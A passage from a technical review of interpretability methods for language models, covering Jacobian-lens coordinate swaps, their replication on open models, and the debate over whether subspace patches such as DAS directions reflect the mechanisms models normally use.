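| Swap at double strength | (2.2, 2.6, 2) | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.95 |
| Subtract projection, add equal amount | (1.8, 3.4, 2) | −0.75 | 4.25 | 4.34 |

In general, for vectors of length one, the cruder edit uses the coefficient h·v_s = c_s + ρc_t instead of c_s − c_t. The difference is (1 + ρ)c_t, so the two edits agree when the activation contains none of the target concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the coordinate swap as their general method but describe one experiment in terms of the cruder edit. They asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. It chose soccer, but named rugby when they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every token position. In such experiments they chose targets that were not among the model's ten most likely answers,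 so c_t was probably small and the choice of formula may have made little difference.

The swap in the example leaves the norm of h unchanged. The squared length of the part in the plane is

c_s²‖v_s‖² + c_t²‖v_t‖² + 2c_s c_t(v_s·v_t)

and exchanging c_s and c_t does not alter this sum if the vectors have equal length. Geometrically, the swap is then a reflection. The next normalisation therefore does not shrink the other components, as it often does after plain addition.

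If the vectors differ in length, the swap can change the norm. If v_t in the example were twice as long, (1.2, 1.6, 0), the coefficients would be 2.25 and 0.625, and the swap would produce (3.325, 3.6, 2). The norm would rise by 41%, and normalisation would then shrink the third coordinate by 29% relative to its value without the swap. J-lens vectors are rows of W_U J, which need not be equally long. *J-Comm*, which uses J-lens vectors to pass information between models, first scales each one to unit length. The swap formula that Gurnee and colleagues published does not include this step, so an experimenter who wants to preserve the norm should add it.

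### Changing a step that the model does not write down

Gurnee and colleagues used swaps mainly on prompts that require an intermediate reasoning step. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to a spider and from a spider to 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the most likely next token changed from 8 to 6.

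That the new answer fits the new animal is better evidence than the loss of the old one. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering 8, but few would make it answer 6 in particular. (It could still reach 6 through a pathway that it leaves idle on ordinary text.)

Other swaps changed a planned rhyme and an answer in Chinese. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-lens readout before it began the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the swap affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Another prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the J-lens readout in the middle layers, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese character for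 big to the one for long.

To measure how often this works, they assembled 50 prompts that each depend on one unstated intermediate fact, and picked each swap target at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful only when the answer implied by the target became the model's most likely next token. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Anthropic models from late 2025, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the corresponding rows of W_U, without the Jacobian, flipped the answer substantially less often on all three models.

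An arithmetic prompt gave a sharper test. Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by way of 21 and 42, and the J-lens also shows the word "doubled". The three swaps below each made the implied answer the model's top prediction or substantially more likely:

| Swap | Calculation it implies | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

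The first two swaps both put in 63 but led to different answers, which would be hard to explain if the vector for 63 simply favoured a particular output. The later steps of the calculation operated on that vector. Swapping either of the first two operands, 4 or 17, had essentially no effect, so the model apparently does the first addition without using the vectors for 4 and 17.

### Whether the swapped vectors contain the answer

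The spider result could also be explained without an intermediate step. The vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6", so swapping the animals' coordinates would also swap part of the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping intermediates, such as spider and ant, works only through an overlap with the answers. They compared this swap at different depths with one that exchanged the answers directly, such as 8 and 6. If the overlap were the only cause, both swaps should start working at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the swap of intermediates took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

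A method that does not use the J-lens gave consistent results. On an arithmetic prompt with the same numbers, Gurnee and colleagues built directions by subtracting the average activation over prompts where an intermediate result was 21 from the average over prompts where it had some other value. Adding such a direction at a single layer of Opus 4.5 changed the answer when the layer was around 71% of the way through the network. The matching edit for 42 worked at around 79%, and the one for the final answer, 49, worked only in the last few layers.

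*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned, describes a subtler version of the rival explanation. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for being a capital city. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then compute in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, and add the two corresponding vectors, without identifying France as an intermediate step.

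The algebra shows why this would be a problem for the swap. If k is the capital-city direction, then

v_Paris = v_France + k

v_Beijing = v_China + k

v_Beijing − v_Paris = v_China − v_France

Under the parallel account, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals would add multiples of the same vector, so a successful country swap would not be evidence that the model had used the country. The two swaps should then have been about equally effective, but at layers between the two steps the country swap was much more effective. Nanda accepts this depth comparison as good evidence against the parallel account for Claude.

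The comparison came out differently on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia computed a J-lens for it and repeated the experiment on a new set of multi-hop facts. Swapping the intermediates had a weak effect, and swapping the answers worked better throughout. Nanda's explanation is that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy, and that many involved pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are linearly related. On those prompts, a successful intermediate swap is not evidence that the model used an intermediate step. The answer swap is therefore a necessary control for each new model and set of prompts.

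### One swap under sixteen different questions

If many parts of the model read the J-lens vector for a country, one swap should change the answer to any question about that country. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

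The full experiment used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. Each category had four members, giving 12 ordered pairs to swap and 16 × 12 = 192 trials in total. The answer for the new concept became the most likely next token in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the size of the edit raised this to 101 trials (53%).

Success rates varied widely between categories. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none of 48. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the source concept was present before the edit, using the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the concept's J-lens vector. This similarity predicted success well, and it was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

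This is expected from the difference formula, because when the activation contains little of the source concept, c_s is small and so is the edit. In most failures, the model kept its original answer, and the answer for the new concept often appeared lower in its list of likely tokens. Both observations are consistent with an edit that has the right direction but is too small.

Doubling the edit partly makes up for that, but it no longer swaps the two coefficients. In the worked example, it produces coefficients of 0.25 and 3.25, neither of which the original activation had. The 25 additional successes are therefore closer to ordinary steering, and they are weaker evidence about whether the model uses these coordinates at their normal strengths.

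Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the failure on number words. The model may handle small integers without using anything like the J-lens vectors, or it may represent them along directions that the vectors for number tokens do not match. The arithmetic prompt shows that number swaps can work, at least for intermediate results that appear clearly in the J-lens.

### Reports that change and fluent text that does not

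A concept can be clearly visible in the J-lens without influencing what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight short passages, each in a language the text never names. They asked different questions about each passage and swapped the coordinates of the passage's language with those of another language across the question's tokens.

After a swap to French on a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency used before the euro. Across the eight passages, these kinds of answers matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial.

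The swap had little effect on two other tasks. When the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the passage contained a French sentence and the model was asked whether the language changed partway through, it still answered yes. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about as often in these tasks as in the others, so its presence alone did not predict which tasks the swap would affect.

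Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses J-lens vectors to report on a passage and to reason flexibly about it, but not for routine processing such as continuing a text. Their evidence is a little weaker than that, because they edited activations only at the question tokens. The activations on the passage still encoded Spanish, and the model could use attention to retrieve that information when it wrote the continuation. The experiment shows more firmly that fluent continuation doesn't depend on the language coordinate at the question tokens.

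A second experiment edited every position. The model read passages with lines of roughly equal length and had to either continue the text with line breaks in the right places, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number. The swap moved every count in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties. For one passage, the reported length changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter changed from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were.

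In the line-break condition, number tokens were entirely absent from the top of the J-lens readout, so the swap probably had little to exchange. The readout, more than the swap's null result, suggests that the model tracks line width by some other means. The Spanish passages make a stronger case because the concept was present there for the swap to exchange.

### Results on other models

Most of the evidence for coordinate swaps comes from Anthropic's own models, whose internals outside researchers cannot access. There have been only a few attempts on open models, and their results are mixed.

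Nanda and two co-workers found a weak but positive effect when they swapped the item Qwen 3.6 27B was about to name. Swaps on multilingual prompts worked as they had in Claude. Swaps on poetry and arithmetic prompts failed, and Nanda suggests experimenter error or the weaker model as possible reasons. The team computed its J-lens from 25 prompts, while Anthropic used a thousand. The smaller number is unlikely to explain the failures, since Gurnee and colleagues found that even ten prompts gave a J-lens nearly as good.

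*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the experiments on models that run the residual stream through the same layers several times. On a Qwen model, the sixteen-question swap succeeded in 42% of 192 trials, close to the 40% for Claude, and the two-hop swap succeeded in 52%. Two further models had lower success rates, 38% and 13% on the sixteen questions and 29% and 6% on two-hop prompts.

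In the looped models, the effect of an edit could also wear off. When the experimenters swapped the concept only during the second loop, later loops recomputed the original concept from the unedited context and partly restored the original answer. Something similar could happen across the layers of an ordinary transformer, which is one reason to apply a swap at every position and across a band of layers.

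The J-lens has also been tried on GPT-2 small and medium, which date from 2019 and have at most 355 million parameters. It predicted the model's next token less well than W_U alone at 33 of the 34 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly in Claude, and they regard that as a strength, so this result alone doesn't contradict theirs. But on GPT-2 the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which it should be good at. The test didn't include swaps, so it is relevant to them only indirectly, in that the vectors may be of little use in very small models.

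Nanda gives a general reason to expect more trouble with swaps than with reading. A J-lens vector is an estimate that contains some error. When researchers only read the lens, the error adds some noise to a ranked list. A swap writes the error into the residual stream, where it can affect every later layer. An imperfect vector also removes only part of the source concept, so experimenters may be tempted to strengthen the edit, which writes in more of the error.

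### Concepts longer than one token

A J-lens vector exists only for a single token, so a standard swap cannot exchange Tchaikovsky for Beethoven. Gurnee and colleagues tried a workaround called a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without containing it, and averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. They then subtracted the average for all other words and rescaled the result to allow for how activations normally vary. The resulting directions come from contrasting prompts, but they can be used in the same swap formula.

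Swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not. Across 112 swaps, only the J-lens did markedly worse when the concept had more than one token.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, derive their vectors with fewer resources. They insert the concept into a fixed prompt, which contains an instruction to remember it followed by the unrelated statement that Paris is the capital of France. They subtract the usual background from the activations on that statement and average the result. They then use the J-lens to transfer the vector to other layers.

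Their edit also differs from a coordinate swap. They use pairs of prompts that ask the same kind of question about two concepts, C and D. In outline, they delete the component of the first prompt's activation along v_C and then add βv_D, where β is the strength of D in the second prompt's activation. The size of the addition comes from a real example of the new concept, as in ordinary patching, so it doesn't shrink when C is weak or change sign when D is already present. The edit requires a second run of the model and doesn't guarantee that the activation's norm stays the same.

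Separating deletion from addition also lets Gong and colleagues test each on its own. They ran 2,400 trials on each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a trial as a clean swap when the answer for D was among the ten most likely tokens and the answer for C was not. The table gives percentages of trials for their J-lens version.

| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B: new answer in top ten | Llama-3.1-8B: old answer in top ten | Llama-3.1-8B: clean swap | Qwen3.6-27B: clean swap | Llama-3.3-70B: clean swap |
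|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and add | 45.5 | 17.2 | 38.2 | 15.7 | 59.0 |
| Add only | 39.6 | 38.7 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 54.9 |
| Delete only | 4.0 | 33.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Add a random direction | 3.6 | 89.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Deleting the old concept removed the old answer from the top ten in about two thirds of the trials on Llama-3.1-8B, but the new answer appeared hardly more often than after adding a random direction of the same size. An experiment that counted only the disappearance of the old answer would have scored deletion as a success. Adding the new concept does bring up the new answer. Combining addition with deletion helps a lot in the 8B model but only slightly in the 70B model, where addition alone already removes most of the old answers.

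The lowest of the five rates was on Qwen3.6-27B, which Nanda also had trouble with. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 54% to 70% for Claude, because reaching the top ten is easier than reaching first place, and the prompts were different.

Template vectors produced clean swaps in only 1.4% to 9.8% of Gong and colleagues' trials, but in the study of Claude they performed about as well as J-lens vectors on single-token concepts and better on longer ones. The difference could come from the models, how each group built the templates, or how each applied the edit.

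### Exchanging one coordinate or everything else

A successful swap shows that the exchanged coordinates matter, but the rest of the activation may matter too. One way to check is to exchange everything except those coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues make this kind of comparison by splitting concept vectors into a J-lens part and a remainder. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides a simpler example with a single direction.

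*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether a model can detect a vector added to its residual stream. The experimenters made vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread and justice, from the model's activations on prompts, without using a dictionary. They added one vector at a time to Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model detected the vectors often for some concepts and rarely for others. The experimenters split the concepts into a success group of 242 and a failure group of 258, and defined a direction, d, as the difference between the two groups' average vectors.

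They wanted to know whether detection depends only on how far a vector extends along d. Each concept vector v splits into two parts:

v = (v·d)d + remainder

The projection swap replaced v·d with the value from a random concept in the other group and kept the rest of v, while the residual swap kept v·d and replaced the rest.

| Vectors from | Unchanged | Projection swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
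| Success group | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Failure group | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap moved the detection rate between 38% and 47% of the way from one group's original level to the other's, so detection depends to a similar degree on d and on something outside it. If only d mattered, the projection swap would have exchanged the groups' detection rates, and the residual swap would have changed nothing. Without the residual swap, the drop from 66.1% to 39.0% under the projection swap could easily have been mistaken for proof that d was the direction responsible.

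This experiment exchanges one coordinate between two vectors, whereas a coordinate swap exchanges two coordinates within one vector. The experimenters also edited the vector they injected, not the model's own activation, so the result concerns how the model responds to an artificial disturbance. The same two tests would work on a model's own activations if the plane of v_s and v_t replaced d and an activation from a second prompt supplied the remainder.

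## Patches that work by a route the model does not normally use

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed a model's answer from 8 to 6, but the edit could have worked through a part of the model that is inactive on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a patch replaces only part of an activation.

### The argument and a toy case

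Suppose a researcher patches along one direction u, of length one, from an activation h₂ into an activation h. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. The patch adds ((h₂ − h)·u)u. It measures how far the two activations differ along u and writes that difference along u.
2. To change the output as if a feature had changed, the patch needs two things. The two activations must differ along u, and later layers must respond to movement along u.
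3. These can come from different parts of u. One part may vary with the feature although nothing later reads it (a disconnected part). Another may be able to affect the output although it has the same value on all ordinary prompts (a dormant part).
4. Because the patch writes along the whole of u, variation in the disconnected part moves the dormant part to a value it never has on ordinary prompts.
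5. So a patch along u can change the output as if the feature had changed, even if the model never uses u to carry that feature.

For example, let the activation be (a, b), where a is −1 or +1 depending on the feature and b is 0 on every input. The output equals b, and no later part of the model uses a. Suppose we patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along u = (1, 1)/√2. The difference is (2, 0). Its inner product with u is √2, so its projection onto u is √2u = (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0, as does patching only a or only b.

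Patching along the remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, adds (1, −1) and lowers the output to −1, so one could also say that two directions both carry the feature and always cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it unlikely as a general account of real models.

They propose two main checks. The first splits u into the part that later layers read and the part they do not, then patches along the first part alone. In the toy case, that part is (0, 1), and patching along it has no effect. The second patches the whole activation. If that has much less effect than patching along u, something in the rest of the activation must be offsetting the effect of patching along u.

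### Learning a direction by its effect

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known way to learn such directions. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of a task, with a variable such as which of two names came first. DAS then takes pairs of prompts, patches along a trial direction from one prompt into the other, and compares the language model's output with the output the causal model predicts. It keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to make the two outputs agree as often as possible. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. DAS can also learn several directions at once. Because its training rewards the patch's effect regardless of the route, DAS would find (1, 1)/√2 in the toy case.

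### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real example in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The model has to complete sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to somebody. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but contributes little to the task.

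This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden space has no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in that hidden space and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names and a new sentence template. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's logit lead over the repeated name that each patch removed, and how often the model then answered with the repeated name. At 100%, the lead is gone on average; a negative number means it grew.

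| Patch | MLP: lead removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: lead removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction fails both checks because most of its effect depends on a component that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes the first check, and patching the whole residual-stream activation also has a large effect.

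Two further tests make a poor choice of direction a less likely explanation. With 100 dimensions instead of one, the MLP patch removed 62% of the lead, but only 17% when the read and unread parts could no longer act together. Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect than before. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from the layer's position in the network.

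The MLP patch writes approximately along the residual-stream direction that the name-picking heads do use, and the model's normal later computation then produces the answer. This matters for swaps too. If later steps respond sensibly to an edit, that shows those steps are real, but the model may still not normally use the edited coordinate.

### Facts and weight edits

A second experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP's hidden activations at the last token of the subject. Patching along this direction very often made the model give the other fact's answer. The effect disappeared when they kept only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

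They connected this to ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along a single vector closely approximated the ROME edit. They scored the intervention on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. When they removed the unread part of the vector, every score fell below 0.001. This may explain the earlier finding that ROME can rewrite a fact in layers that do not seem to store it. An edit that works through a dormant route may be acceptable to someone who only wants the new fact, but it does not show where the model stored the old one.

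### Why the residual stream is safer

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The signal goes around the MLP, but the MLP also receives it as input, so its hidden activations vary with the feature. The MLP's output weights can write in nearly any direction.

At a given token position, nothing can bypass the residual stream in this way, because the stream's sum includes every earlier layer's contribution. The stream also has less room for directions that all later components ignore. Makelov and colleagues found none after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, so their first check had to focus on what the three main name-picking heads read. Their learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts those heads' attention, and the heads already known to carry the position signal were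 the ones that wrote to it. They recommend working in the residual stream and confirming a direction's role with evidence of this kind.

The recommendation handles disconnected parts better than dormant ones. A direction in the residual stream can be dormant, with a constant value on all ordinary text, and still change the output when a patch changes that value. Attention can also carry information past a patch that edits only one token position.

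### The reply from DAS researchers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that any of this is an illusion. They begin with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues call the h₃ direction faithful, because it carries x to the output, and call (1, 1, 0)/√2 illusory. Patching in the value from a new input along either direction changes the output to that new input.

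Wu and colleagues calculate that even h₃ fails the first check, because its read part keeps only 20% of the effect. They get this figure because they leave the read part shorter than length one. Rescaled to length one, as in the original experiments, the read part is (0, 2, 1)/√5. When the input changes from 1 to 5, patching along this direction adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and raises the output by 4, which is the full effect. Their footnote says that rescaling would make the failure worse, but in this example it removes the failure.

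The check still can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the output depends on only one direction. As a result, h₃ and the illusory direction have the same read part, and both pass. Both papers also point out that rotating the hidden coordinates can give the illusory direction the role that h₃ had. The network shows how the effect arises, but it is a poor test for identifying the true direction.

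A more general point in the reply holds up. Ordinary activations vary partly in ways that don't affect later computation, so a faithful direction may well include a part that later computation doesn't use. A direction is suspect if it loses its effect when that part is removed.

Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. They reproduced the GPT-2 result, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything, since their own work with DAS had reached about 85% on another task. They also say the logit measure can exaggerate an effect, because moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three effects of this size would together change the answer.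 The effect is real, but a researcher who followed normal DAS practice would not have reported the MLP direction as a discovery.

For the facts, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may produce a direction that only yields one particular answer. Their objection weakens the experiment as evidence about properly trained DAS directions. It does not affect the narrower result that a patch can change a fact where replacing the whole MLP activation does not.

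The two papers establish less than their titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues showed that the effect of a partial patch is not enough evidence that the model uses the patched direction, and the random MLP is their best support for this. They did not show that DAS directions with high accuracy on new prompts are often misleading. Moving along the direction does control the output in every one of these cases, so the word "illusion" fits only claims about how the model normally works.

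### High accuracy does not rule it out

Liu and Chen (2026) supplied the missing evidence about accurate directions in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added small hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could influence the answer when an edit moved later activations out of their usual range. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which patches had depended on them.

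On a task about choosing "he" or "she", DAS trained on the altered GPT-2 succeeded in 87% to 91% of cases when the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range. In 90% to 95% of those successes, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. Across all four models, this share was 81% to 100%. On subject–verb agreement, for which GPT-2 has its own strong signal, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When an easier hidden route exists, high accuracy therefore does not show that a patch works by the model's normal route.

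To check how often such routes exist in unaltered models, Liu and Chen reran successful patches while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer. For standard patches, at most 0.8% of successes lost more than a typical answer's margin. In the altered models, this test detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-route successes that pushed single neurons out of range. It detected at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, so the test could miss routes of that kind even if they were common.

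A patched activation's distance from ordinary activations does not reliably show whether the patch worked by the model's normal route. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded by the wrong route tended to produce activations closer to ordinary ones than genuine successes did. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes a related distinction between activations outside the ordinary range that are harmless and those that are harmful because they mislead researchers about the natural mechanism.

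Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why training finds these directions. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching the whole activation has the effect w·Δ, while patching along u has the effect (w·u)(Δ·u). The largest value that any single direction can reach is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

which occurs halfway between w and Δ. In the toy case, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (2, 0), so the whole patch has an effect of 0 and the best single direction has an effect of 1. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects pushes DAS towards that direction.

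Moving from the MLP to the residual stream doesn't remove the problem. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction at the last layer moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, instead of maximising its own effect, removed most such excesses. In earlier layers, DAS also exceeded the whole-activation patch at most sites, including some where that patch had no significant effect. In the GPT-2 success case, DAS slightly exceeded the whole-activation patch, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

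### Directions from sparse autoencoders

SAE training does not take the effect of a patch into account, so it does not favor directions that combine a disconnected part with a dormant one. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments on similar grounds. Its method chooses subspaces whose activations depend on one another as little as possible. In the toy case, the coordinates along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both equal a/√2 on every ordinary prompt, so each determines the other, and such a method would avoid that split.

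If b is always 0, reconstruction also discourages decoder directions from having a component along b, because that component adds an error every time the feature is active, unless another active feature cancels it. Reconstruction doesn't limit the size of an encoder direction's component along b, because that component never changes the encoder's reading. This is another reason to steer with the decoder direction.

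The protection has two gaps. First, features that usually occur together can have components that cancel, and steering only one of them leaves its component uncancelled. Second, a patch takes its size from a real activation, but the experimenter can make a steering coefficient as large as they like. Additive steering can therefore activate a dormant direction without any disconnected part to supply the variation.

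Liu and Chen's results show that an overly strong patch can activate a hidden route even if its direction was never trained on that route. They took DAS directions learned on the original models and applied them to altered models with planted pathways, at 0.2 to 4 times the size of a normal patch. On the pronoun task, planted pathways that drove individual neurons out of range supplied most of the margin in 31% to 77% of successes, depending on model and pathway type. Liu and Chen built some of the pathways to respond to this kind of overshoot, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in normal models. Clamping an SAE feature at ten times its maximum carries the same risk.

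### What ordinary behaviour leaves open about the J-lens

J-lens vectors come from derivatives of the output. If no later computation depends on a direction, the derivative along it is zero, so the vectors have no component there. But a derivative also measures how the output would change if a dormant coordinate moved, even if it never does, so the vectors can still have a component along that coordinate.

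In a variant of the toy case, the output is a + kb, and b is still always 0. The output on ordinary activations equals a for every k, so ordinary behaviour cannot reveal k. The J-lens vector, however, points along (1, k). With k = 2, patching along this vector from a = −1 to a = +1 adds (0.4, 0.8), which raises the output by 0.4 through a and 1.6 through b. The patch passes both of Makelov and colleagues' checks, because the whole-activation patch also raises the output by 2 and the vector has no component that the output ignores. Yet four fifths of the effect runs through b, a coordinate that the model never uses.

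*How to track your tangent space* proves a general version. It treats ordinary activations as points on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The model's behaviour on those points determines its derivatives along the surface, but not those at right angles to it. If no single direction runs along the surface at every point, one can change the average Jacobian by any matrix without changing the output on any ordinary activation. The theorem covers smooth functions in general and doesn't guarantee that a transformer's weights can realise each one. In the paper's small demonstration on a language model, retraining changed a J-lens readout substantially while the model's outputs stayed nearly the same.

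However, the off-surface derivatives of normally trained models are far from arbitrary. On three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, a lens built only from derivatives along the surface was substantially worse at revealing intermediate concepts. Much of the J-lens's useful information came from derivatives at right angles to the surface. One reason is that derivatives along the surface increasingly cancel when averaged at later layers. The paper suggests that training favours simple functions, which would make a model's response just off the surface informative about its behaviour on the surface.

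J-lens directions can therefore be useful for finding concepts even if a swap along them works partly through responses that ordinary text never triggers. One could test for this by removing from v_t − v_s the part along which ordinary activations do not vary, then repeating the swap. In the modified toy case, that leaves only movement along a. In a real model, the directions in which ordinary activations vary are hard to estimate. In a small network with known geometry, estimates from neighbouring activations were noisy, though a method based on derivatives from the input worked well. Liu and Chen's test avoids this difficulty because it needs only the normal ranges of later neurons, but it can miss unusual combinations of values that are each within range, and it covers only MLP neurons at the final token.

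## What orthogonality does and does not protect

A steering edit can change features other than its target even when it works through the model's normal mechanism. The common geometric argument that steering along one feature direction should not affect features whose directions are orthogonal to it conflates several kinds of independence, and its premises often fail in language models.

### Four kinds of independence

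Take two features, 1 and 2, with decoder directions d₁ and d₂, encoder directions e₁ and e₂, and activations f₁ and f₂. People who call them independent can mean any of these:

| Kind of independence | Condition |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal decoder directions | d₁·d₂ = 0 |
| Feature 1 is invisible to feature 2's encoder | e₂·d₁ = 0 |
| Uncorrelated activations | f₁ and f₂ have zero covariance on ordinary text |
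| No causal effect | Changing feature 1 does not change feature 2 later in the model |

The decoder directions for "cat" and "happy" from the first section, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), overlap. But happy's detector, (0, 1.25), is orthogonal to the cat direction, so adding cat does not change the detector's output.

Adding one feature's decoder direction can also change another feature's encoder reading when the two decoder directions are orthogonal. Suppose d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and a third feature writes along (0.6, 0.8). The encoder direction for feature 2 has to be tilted to (−1.33, 1) so that it doesn't respond to the third feature. Adding 3d₁ then lowers the reading for feature 2 by 4.

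Correlation between two features doesn't show whether one affects the other. Features for thunder and umbrellas may be active in the same stories about storms without the model computing either from the other. A feature can also affect another that it is uncorrelated with. Suppose a set of reviews consists of "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" in equal numbers. A negation feature is then uncorrelated with a feature for overall praise, because half of the reviews are positive with or without a negation. Yet adding a negation to any review reverses its verdict.

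A layer can read "spider" along one direction and write "eight" along an orthogonal one, so steering along the first changes the activation along the second.

### The argument from right angles

Orthogonal directions guarantee harmless steering only if the model reads feature 2 along d₂, later layers keep the directions orthogonal, and feature 1 does not cause feature 2.

The three-feature case breaks the first assumption, because the best detector for feature 2 does not point along d₂. A real model also has no single detector for feature 2. Every neuron and attention head that uses the feature has its own weights, and an edit must be orthogonal to all of those weights to avoid affecting these components.

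The residual stream carries d₁ and d₂ forward unchanged, but the layers that read them may not keep them orthogonal. For example, a weight matrix that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.45. Thresholds can also make the two features interact. Suppose a neuron outputs f₁ + f₂ − 5 when this is positive and zero otherwise. If f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 4, the neuron outputs zero. Adding 5d₁ raises its output to 4, and any change in f₂ then changes the output by the same amount. Normalisation also shrinks feature 2 whenever an orthogonal edit increases the activation's norm.

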